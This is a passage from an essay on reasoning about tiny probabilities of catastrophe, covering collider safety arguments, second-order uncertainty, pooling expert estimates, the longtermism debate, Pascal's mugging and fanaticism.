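"Not-F" usually covers several rival views, some of which may predict the same harm. Suppose the physicist also has 10 percent credence in a second theory, incompatible with the first, that puts the chance of disaster at 3 percent. That adds 0.3 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.4 percent. Refuting one theory removes only its contribution to the total. If both theories could be true together, adding their contributions would count some cases twice.

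A rival framework can also predict the opposite, that the precaution would cause the disaster. The physicist then needs to calculate the risk of cancelling the experiment as well as the risk of running it. Suppose the first theory still has a credence of 2 percent and gives a 5 percent chance of disaster if the experiment runs. A rival, also at 2 percent, gives a 5 percent chance of an equally bad disaster if it does not run, perhaps because nobody would then learn of some other danger in time. The probability of disaster is 0.1 percent either way, so the danger no longer gives her a reason to prefer one option.

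This is a numerical version of the many-gods objection, and the two risks seldom offset each other exactly. If the rival deserves a credence of only 0.5 percent, cancelling the experiment carries a risk of 0.025 percent, and running it is still more dangerous. Someone who wants to neutralise a threat by naming a rival therefore has to show that the rival is about as credible, which takes the same kind of evidence as supporting the threat.

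### The collider disasters

Ord and colleagues use the same formula to ask how far anyone should trust an expert's assurance that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main examples are the Large Hadron Collider and an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Critics feared three disasters:

- Empty space might not be in its state of lowest energy. A violent enough collision could then start a bubble of "true vacuum" that expands at the speed of light and leaves behind a universe in which nothing can live.
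- A collider might make strangelets, small clumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary atoms. If strangelets are stable and have a negative charge, they might convert one atomic nucleus after another until they had transformed the whole planet.
- A collider might make a black hole that survives and swallows the Earth.

The usual reply, the cosmic ray argument, is that particles from space have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. One difficulty is that the debris from these collisions flies off at great speed, while head-on collisions in a collider can leave slow debris that has more time to react with its surroundings.

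In a 1999 study of strangelets, Arnon Dar and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and destroy the stars, so the number of observed stellar explosions limits how many strangelets there can be. Dar and colleagues put the risk from the Brookhaven machine below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

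In 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an error in the reasoning behind its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if the laws of nature destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this with evidence about when planets form, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

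In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge. The Earth would slow down a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray, so the Earth's survival would show that such black holes are harmless. Third, even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

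The only figure for the danger comes from a conference talk in Oxford, where Mangano put the probability at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. The chance that physicists have made a mistake is far greater than that.

### How often are careful arguments wrong?

With X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the expert's argument is sound, Ord and colleagues write:

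P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A report gives only P(X given A), the probability of a disaster if the report's reasoning is correct. If it concludes that the disaster is impossible, that probability is zero, but the overall probability, P(X), can still be above zero because the report may be mistaken.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general background science, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. Theory and model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering. The probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of the three:

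P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

At 99.9, 99 and 99.5 percent, for example, the argument as a whole is about 98.4 percent likely to be sound.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's cooling that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but an inadequate model. They didn't account for the energy that one form of lithium would add, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. One fisherman died from the fallout. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

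For the frequency of such mistakes, Ord and colleagues collected figures published up to 2008:

| Kind of work | Rate of error |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers formally retracted | about 6 in 100,000 |
| The same, if all journals got the scrutiny of the best | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% flawed |
| Drug doses in hospitals | about 1–2% wrong |
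| Spreadsheets in practical use | about 88% with errors |

"Probing the Improbable" concludes that one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a single simple calculation, and that major flaws in published arguments are probably at least that common. The first conclusion is fairly well supported. The second is harder to apply to a disaster, because most of the flaws in the *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* sample were rounding and copying errors, and a wrong last digit would not change a finding that a machine is safe. On the other hand, retractions undercount flawed papers, because journals retract only those whose faults somebody has noticed. The figures show that a one in a billion chance of error is not credible for a single argument, but they don't establish the error rate for arguments about colliders.

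Separate arguments can reduce the problem. If two independent arguments for safety each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The three arguments about black holes were an attempt at this, but they are not fully independent, because a deep enough error in modern physics could undermine all of them.

### Why the same doubt can raise or lower the estimate

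Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The estimated risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

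The true risk could also be lower than one in a billion, but correcting the error can lower the estimate by at most one in a billion, and it can raise it by much more. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Anyone who learned that the model was broken would go back to what they would have believed without it, perhaps that the race was even.

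Doubt about an argument for danger lowers the estimate of danger because the argument may be wrong. Suppose a theorist calculates that an experiment is 90 percent likely to end in disaster, and a reader gives the theorist's argument a one in ten chance of being sound. Without the argument, the reader would put the risk at 0.1 percent. The reader's estimate is then (0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 0.1%), or about 9 percent. People who warn of disputed threats often point out, correctly, that experts make mistakes, but their own arguments can be mistaken too, and allowing for that lowers the estimate.

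Sometimes doubt about the premise doesn't change the estimate. If a billion people enter a lottery, each has a one in a billion chance of winning, and a suspicion that someone has rigged it is no reason to raise the estimate for any particular player. One in a billion was the starting estimate before anyone made an argument about that player, so doubting the premise only returns us to the same figure.

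In the calculation about the report, the weak point is the last input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It controls the result almost completely:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

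Researchers can count retractions and wrong doses, but nobody has a record of worlds in which a safety argument about a collider turned out to be flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people and a project may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and concluded in 2008 that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the risk.

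Their caution is reasonable, but 0.15 percent is not obviously a low limit here. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but the Earth would be destroyed only if the collider made black holes and they survived, lost their charge and grew quickly. If each of these four steps had a one in ten chance given the ones before, the combined chance would be one in 10,000, well under the limit. However, an error serious enough to overturn the safety argument might also make the steps more likely than they now seem.

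Critics complained that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, which is in effect Hansson's test of alternative effects. This reply works for pencils, but with a collider there is at least a described mechanism by which running it could cause disaster. How much that mechanism should count depends on how credible the framework behind it is.

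### The aggregation puzzle

In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson asked how uncertainty about an estimate should affect whether a risk falls below the de minimis threshold. Suppose a scientist puts the probability that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion (the first-order probability), but the probability that her assessment is correct (the second-order probability) is only 1 percent. It would be ridiculous to ignore the substance on such weak grounds.

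If a regulator multiplies the two numbers, however, the result is one in 100 billion, so a less reliable estimate makes the substance seem safer. The regulator could instead multiply the probability that the substance is safe by 1 percent, which makes the substance seem very unsafe. Carter and Peterson find this more sensible but arbitrary, because they see no reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

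Setting separate thresholds for the size of a risk and the reliability of its estimate doesn't help either. Suppose a regulator may ignore a risk only if it is below a set limit and its estimate is at least 95 percent reliable. The regulator could then ignore a risk just under the limit if its estimate was 95 percent reliable, but not a risk thousands of times smaller if its estimate was 94.9 percent reliable.

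In *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, Steglich-Petersen defends starting from the probability that an activity is safe. He thinks this is the probability that matters if the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the activity, as in the Wingspread wording. Carter and Peterson reply that a burden of proof settles who must supply the evidence but not how to combine it. They seem right.

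Steglich-Petersen also points out that an unreliable estimate doesn't always mean more risk. A man in Baltimore reads that there is an 80 percent chance of thunderstorms, then realises that he may have been looking at the forecast for Chicago. This gives him no reason to think storms are more likely. Carter and Peterson reply that the two cities have similar weather, whereas most risks that reach public debate are too large to ignore. Their reply makes a claim about how dangerous something is likely to be when the estimate is wrong, and neither of their two multiplications includes that claim.

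Adding it resolves much of the puzzle. Suppose that when such an estimate is wrong, the chance of cancer is one in 10,000. Then:

P(cancer) = (0.01 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁴

Starting from safety, the regulator gets (0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁹)) + (0.99 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)), or about 99.99 percent, which is the same answer. The two procedures conflicted only because each left out what happens if the estimate is mistaken. The regulator still needs a basis for the figure of one in 10,000, which can be as hard to find as it was for the collider.

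In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Jeroen Hopster instead thinks multiplication is correct as long as people fix the outcome at the realistic worst case. If scientists say that the North Sea may rise by up to one metre this century, doubts about their models could be a reason to consider a larger rise, and so to be more cautious. But once they have allowed for those doubts and settled on two metres as the realistic worst case, weaker evidence that the sea could rise that far gives people less reason to prepare for it.

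Hopster is right about that case, which has the same structure as the physicist's speculative theory. In both, the evidence supports the danger, so little danger remains if the evidence fails. Carter and Peterson's scientist has evidence for safety, so its failure should raise the estimate of danger. Hopster's method also requires people to know the realistic worst case before they start, which they can't work out without judging how far to trust the models.

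Carter and Peterson also raise the worry that doubts about the second-order probability call for a third-order one, and so on without end. In practice the later doubts may matter less. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper and suppose that it is 90 percent likely to be wrong. If it is wrong, readers should accept the report's original estimate of one in a billion. The combined estimate is then about one in ten million, down from one in a million but still a hundred times the report's figure.

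### Long chains of premises

Most frameworks lead to a harm only through several steps. If a threat requires five things to be true, its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Five steps at 50 percent each give a probability of about 3 percent. Ten steps at 80 percent each give about 11 percent, even though each step sounds quite likely. Adding details to a story therefore usually makes it less probable, though it may also make it more vivid.

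Sceptics can misuse the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His first complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people fail to use conditional probabilities. When estimating the chance of each later stage, the forecaster has to assume that every earlier stage has already happened. A candidate who had won most of the delegates would be much stronger than he had seemed the previous summer.

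If one deep assumption makes several of a theory's premises true together, someone who treats those premises as independent can greatly underestimate the threat. Suppose three locked doors all open with the same key, and a visitor has a 50 percent chance of having brought it. Her chance of getting through all three doors is 50 percent, the same as her chance of getting through one. Multiplying the three chances as if they were independent would give only 12.5 percent.

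Another problem is that people avoid probabilities close to 100 percent because they sound overconfident. In Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who refuses to use them can make any event seem almost impossible by dividing it into enough stages. Six stages at 50 percent each give an overall probability of 1.6 percent, while six at 90 percent each give 53 percent. A sceptic who wants a low answer is therefore tempted to list more stages.

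People who want a high estimate can make the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. They list many separate routes to a disaster and give each a modest probability. Ten independent routes at 5 percent each make the disaster 40 percent likely, although someone judging it as a whole might have said 2 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities is not the mistake in any of these cases. A useful check is to split one step in two, or join two together, and estimate again. If the total changes much, the answer depends on how the story was divided. Yudkowsky's objection also does little to support a threat that depends on several unsupported premises. It shows that a conditional probability can be 95 percent, but someone still has to give a reason to think it is.

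### Pooling the experts

People who can't judge a framework themselves may ask those who can. Suppose one of ten experts puts the chance of a disaster at 50 percent and the other nine put it at 0.1 percent. The simple average is about 5.1 percent, which is frightening for a serious harm.

Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999. To pool ten experts, someone multiplies their odds together and takes the tenth root:

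(1 × (1/999)⁹)^(1/10) ≈ 0.002

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.2 percent. The estimated danger is about 25 times smaller than under the simple average, even though nobody's view has changed.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities. Its example is someone who hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2 percent. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be that one, the law of total probability gives the chance of harm as half of the first estimate plus half of the second, which is the average.

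The geometric mean is more suitable when the experts share a framework and each reads the same facts somewhat inaccurately. It also handles new evidence well. If a study leads every expert to cut their odds to a tenth, the pooled odds fall to a tenth as well. The simple average of the ten experts would fall from 5.1 to about 0.9 percent, whereas a person who began at 5.1 percent should drop to about 0.5 percent after the same study. To avoid this, anyone who averages also has to give the alarmed expert less weight when evidence goes against him.

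In a simple average, one person who says 50 percent can outweigh nine who see almost no danger. The geometric mean is similarly sensitive to very low answers. If one of the nine changed 0.1 percent to one in a billion, the pooled figure would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 percent, and if anyone said zero, it would fall to zero. Anyone who publishes either figure should also name the method and list the individual answers.

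When experts disagree because they accept different frameworks, averaging their estimates is closer to the right idea, but the weights should reflect how credible each framework is. Someone who gives the alarmed expert's theory a credence of 1 percent and the majority's 99 percent will estimate the danger at about 0.6 percent. Giving each of the ten experts an equal vote is a poor substitute for judging credibility, because the weights then depend on which experts were chosen.

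### Is one credible model enough?

Philosophers writing about human extinction and longtermism have recently argued about how little credence a framework needs before it matters. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. David Thorstad examined the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of extinction is high today but will soon become very low if humanity survives. He argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that unless the risk falls in this way, high estimates of it weaken the case for reducing it, since people who escape one catastrophe would probably meet another before long. He thought the hypothesis was poorly supported and probably false.

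Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a high-stakes claim can't be dismissed just because it is probably false. Suppose we have 99 percent credence in a model that values a project at one unit, and 1 percent in a model that values it at a million. The expected value is about 10,000 units, almost all of it from the model that is probably wrong. Someone who calculates only with the likelier model will miss this. Chappell holds that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, unless another possibility of similar weight points the opposite way. He allows people to give a claim a vanishingly small credence if they sincerely think it deserves one.

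Thorstad replied in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He calls the argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". Its users assign a claim a probability such as 1 percent without new evidence, then rely on the high stakes to justify alarm. Anyone can invent claims with high stakes. His example is a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities because so many of them exclude one another, and at most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1 percent.

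The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In the versions that support the largest values, the risk of extinction is 10 to 20 percent this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doubts that this combination deserves a probability of 1 percent, and doesn't find it obvious that it deserves even 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that small probabilities multiply, so a project that depends on three separate claims, each with a 1 percent chance given the others, has a one in a million chance of working as intended.

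In the comments on a copy of the post, Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1 percent was an illustration, and his point was that a critic must show that a high-stakes model is negligible, not just unlikely. Thorstad replied that his academic readers already understand expected value and that he lets them choose their own probabilities. Chappell is right that showing a hypothesis is probably false does not by itself defeat an argument from expected value. But his principle does not help anyone judge whether a particular model is credible, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

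Other commenters tried to settle that question with arguments about the hypothesis itself. David Mathers thought the carols were a poor comparison because they are far more specific, and because people generally want to avoid disasters and so may work to keep the risk low. This is modest evidence, but evidence of this kind can separate one speculative claim from another. A commenter on Chappell's original post argued that believers in the hypothesis were the overconfident ones, since they had to assign an almost impossibly low chance of extinction to each later century, but withdrew the objection after working out that the expected future would be enormous even if the risk declined much more slowly.

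Chappell also rejects the idea that only his side has to produce extensive arguments. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions very implausible, and says that anyone who wants to change another person's starting credence must give that person a reason. The same applies to a disputed threat. It is fair to ask someone who demands that a sceptic give the framework at least 1 percent why it deserves more than its unsupported rivals. A sceptic who answers with 10⁻¹⁵ is making a very confident claim, which also needs a reason.

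## Can enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability?

Even a sceptic who can defend a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ may be vulnerable to an argument about stakes. Multiplying that credence by 10²⁰ deaths gives 100,000 expected deaths, and someone can always describe a larger harm. Philosophers examine this kind of reasoning through an imaginary robbery called Pascal's mugging.

### A threat and an offer

In the original version, from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a stranger demands five dollars. He says our world is a simulation and threatens, if he doesn't get the money, to use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

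Yudkowsky considered assigning such a story a starting probability by Solomonoff induction, a formal method that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the computer program needed to specify it. Magic powers would take a long program, so the mugger's story starts out extremely improbable. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so including it barely lengthens the program while vastly raising the stakes. Even a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as there are letters in the Bible would hardly reduce the expected number of deaths. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not say which rule of reasoning justified his refusal. He worried that an artificial intelligence built to follow the calculation strictly would pay.

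Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over the next day. When Pascal doubts that he has the money, the mugger claims magic powers from the Seventh Dimension and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair exchange. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, and Pascal's expected gain in days is:

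(10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet. His doubts about the mathematics of infinity give him no reason to refuse, because every number in the bargain is finite.

Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to agree on a single credence for every promise. Once that credence is fixed at p, the mugger only has to promise more than 1/p days. If Pascal had said 10⁻³⁰, a promise of 10³² days would have produced the same surplus. Only a credence of exactly zero is safe at any stakes, and someone who starts at zero cannot raise it by the usual rules of probability, even after strong evidence such as seeing the Seventh Dimension for himself.

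### The case for accepting the gamble

Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good or bad outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a guaranteed modest outcome if the first outcome is large enough. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, fanaticism implies that a minute chance of Mega Utopia, and otherwise nothing, is better than a guaranteed Utopia, provided Mega Utopia is sufficiently better. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says such verdicts look like an obvious counterexample to expected value theory, while Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people should accept them.

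Wilkinson's main example is a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend the money on bed nets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. Its work will almost certainly come to nothing, but there is a tiny chance that this donation would bring infinitely many happy lives into existence. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd but does not trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

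He begins with an argument by small steps that he credits to Nicholas Beckstead. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better still. Someone who accepts every such trade and also accepts transitivity must prefer the last option in the series to the first. After 21 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.

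An opponent has to refuse one of these trades, and so hold that at some point no number of extra lives makes up for losing a millionth of the probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism. They may find support in a story from Kosonen's thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). The devil offers a dying person ten years of life with a probability of 0.999 instead of one certain year, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades the chance of living is about 2 in 10²², and the person predictably dies.

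### What refusing it implies

Wilkinson relies more on what else an opponent would have to believe. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If they would give up saving *one* life for certain to take that chance at a big enough prize, their preference depends on scale. Multiplying the numbers of lives by 1,000 reverses it, although the choice has the same structure. If they would not give up even the smallest certain benefit for that chance, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, where no prize at the lower one, however vast, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

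He also argues that opponents must let their choices depend on things they cannot affect. A simple case, adapted from one in Kosonen's thesis, shows how this can happen. A safe option creates one happy life for certain, and a risky option has a 20 percent chance of creating nine. On a distant planet that neither option affects, there is a 20 percent chance of no happy lives and a 10 percent chance of each number from one to eight. The planet has none in exactly the cases in which the gamble pays. For the two places together, the chances are:

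| Total happy lives | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Each number from 2 to 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

The risky option is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach every total above one, so anyone who cares about the total should choose it. The same construction works for a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance if the prize is larger and the planet has more possible populations. Someone who would choose the safe option if they considered only the Earth then has to switch to the risky one because of a planet they cannot influence.

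Wilkinson gets a similar result from uncertainty about how good life was in ancient Egypt, if the uncertainty is wide enough. He then imagines that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley instead. In that case, an opponent of fanaticism may have to judge the gamble to be the better option today, while knowing that they would withdraw that judgment after years of archaeology, whatever they found.

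Fanatics face similar problems. Kosonen describes one that involves the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of flips. The expected number of lives is infinite, because each possible n adds one to the sum: (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … A fanatic will therefore prefer an unplayed game to any finite result. Suppose she holds a ticket for a slightly better game that always gives one extra life. Once she learns how many lives she has won, she will pay $100 to exchange them for a ticket to the ordinary game. She foresees this and, because the ordinary game is worse than the one she has, pays $50 in advance to stop anyone from offering the exchange. She ends up $50 poorer than if she had kept her ticket and refused every deal.

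Kosonen finds the debate inconclusive. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. This intermediate position seems reasonable, since there are damaging arguments against both sides. Even if Wilkinson is right, fanaticism implies only that for each probability, however small, some stake would be large enough to make up for it. It does not show that the stakes of a particular threat are that large, or that giving in would make the harm less likely.

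### A ceiling on value

Someone can accept expected value reasoning and still refuse the mugger if they think there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, then any promise to which Pascal gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ has an expected value of at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a happy day. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, already require such a limit.

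The limit has unpleasant effects when many lives are at stake. Near the ceiling, extra lives add almost no value, so saving some very large number for certain is better than saving any number with a probability just short of one. Kosonen also describes a choice between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings a great many happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In the other, heads brings vastly more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If both numbers of lives are close to the ceiling, the first toss can be better, because the possible second headache outweighs all the extra lives. If there is a floor on how bad things can be, a chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of many more miserable lives.

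A higher limit would move these results further from any realistic choice, but it would also protect Pascal less. If his limit were well above 10¹⁸ days, he would still accept the mugger's final offer.

### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon put the cutoff at one in 10,000. This was his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a possibility he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet preferred one in 144,768. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and allows that the right figure may differ from person to person. By his figure, Bostrom's Pascal should have ignored the mugger's offer. But Pascal's credence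 that the mugger had magic powers, leaving aside whether he would keep his promise, was one in a quadrillion, just large enough to count.

Monton's reason, as Wilkinson explains it, is that people live only once, and not long enough for extreme gambles to average out. Wilkinson finds this somewhat persuasive for choices about one's own life. But he replies that countless agents make such choices in moral matters, and if they all take the gambles, some of the gambles will pay off.

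Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff doesn't solve the problem for those just above it. Kosonen points out that if a probability of one in 2 quadrillion still counts, a large enough prize at those odds is better than any certain benefit, which seems just as fanatical. The result can also depend on how finely people divide up events. The chance that a real robber will knock Pascal out in any given quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but he should still step back. Kosonen considers grouping outcomes of equal value, which deals with some of these cases.

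Small risks also add up across people, as the four farm chemicals did. In one of Kosonen's examples, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an approaching asteroid. If every operator rounds that chance down to zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they would probably have stopped it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore all risks below some threshold will be indifferent between two risks below it, even if one is much smaller.

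Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a narrower justification. Evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to support a definite probability, and this is sometimes a good reason to round down to zero. Under a rule based on the quality of the evidence, a lottery organiser would not ignore a ticket just because there were a great many others. Such a rule avoids some of the odd results of a fixed cutoff, though people still have to judge when the evidence is too coarse.

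### Less belief in bigger promises

Pascal reasoned better when the mugger was offering money, because he thought 20,000 livres much less likely to arrive than 100, since the man probably did not have 20,000. If credence always falls faster than the promise grows, the mugger cannot win by promising more. Kosonen reports that Peter Baumann made this reply to Bostrom in 2009. Robin Hanson had earlier suggested why credence should fall when the threat is to huge numbers of people. That many people cannot all have control over one another, so each person's credence that they have such control should fall in proportion to the number. Kosonen notes that Hanson's argument works less well against an offer to extend Pascal's own life, because it is less surprising for someone to have special control over their own future.

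Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to test the idea. Their Pascal gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of:

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Pascal expects to gain less than a millionth of a day from the mugger's promise, whatever number x the mugger names. The mugger then introduces a Boss, who can arrange for 2ˣ others to make the same promise silently. When Pascal adds up the possibilities for every x, the total has no limit, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so unlikely. He can avoid this result by putting 2ˣ into his own formula, but his only reason for changing it is to keep his wallet.

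That complaint about the formula is fair, but there are better reasons to distrust large promises. A liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so the size of a threat is poor evidence that the speaker can carry it out. Hiller and Hasan also observe that a being with unlimited powers would have little need for anyone's wallet, so the attempted mugging is evidence that the mugger lacks such powers. These points justify a lower credence, but they do not guarantee that it keeps falling as fast as the stakes can rise.

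Pascal might also have misjudged the probability. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, works out how he should allow for this. In one of Russell's models, Pascal is about 95 percent confident that the correct probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹², and his estimates are typically off by a factor of 1,000. If he estimates 10⁻¹², he has probably guessed too high and should divide by 225. He would then turn down an offer that seemed worth 100 times its price but accept one that seemed worth 1,000 times its price. If he estimates 10⁻²⁰, he has probably guessed too low and should raise the figure. He would therefore plan to be wary of muggers who seem unusually honest and to pay those who seem unusually dishonest. Allowing for error changes how much the mugger has to promise, but there is always some promise large enough to justify paying.

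### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own solution adapts the many-gods objection. A stranger in the alley asks Pascal what might happen if he keeps his wallet. Someone else there might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused the mugger. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the original promise. He had overlooked it only because the mugger had drawn his attention to the other remote possibility. Once he considers both, they cancel out, and he can refuse without having to cap value or ignore probabilities below some cutoff.

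A small risk still counts if no equal chance of benefit offsets it. One unnecessary car journey has a very slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and an even slighter chance of making it better. Hiller and Hasan conclude that the driver should take this difference into account.

The difficulty is that the two sides have to balance exactly. Suppose Pascal's credence that refusing will kill 10⁵⁰ people is 10⁻³⁰, and his credence that paying will kill the same number is smaller by one part in a million. The difference between the two is 10⁻³⁶, and the expected number of lives saved by paying is:

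10⁻³⁶ × 10⁵⁰ = 10¹⁴

That is 100 trillion lives, more than 10,000 times the Earth's present population. Yudkowsky had already warned that unless the probabilities cancelled exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence, the tiny remaining difference would dominate the decision.

Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that if the two sides were unequal, Pascal should perhaps accept, but argues that Pascal has no reason to favour either. This is plausible for a mugger, because it is hard to tell even which way the difference goes. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued for taking the threat seriously because people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. But a being who claims unlimited power and demands five dollars may be playing a game in which paying is the wrong move. If each new consideration like these can reverse a decision about trillions of lives, the decision depends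 more on which ones Pascal has thought of than on what he knows about the mugger.

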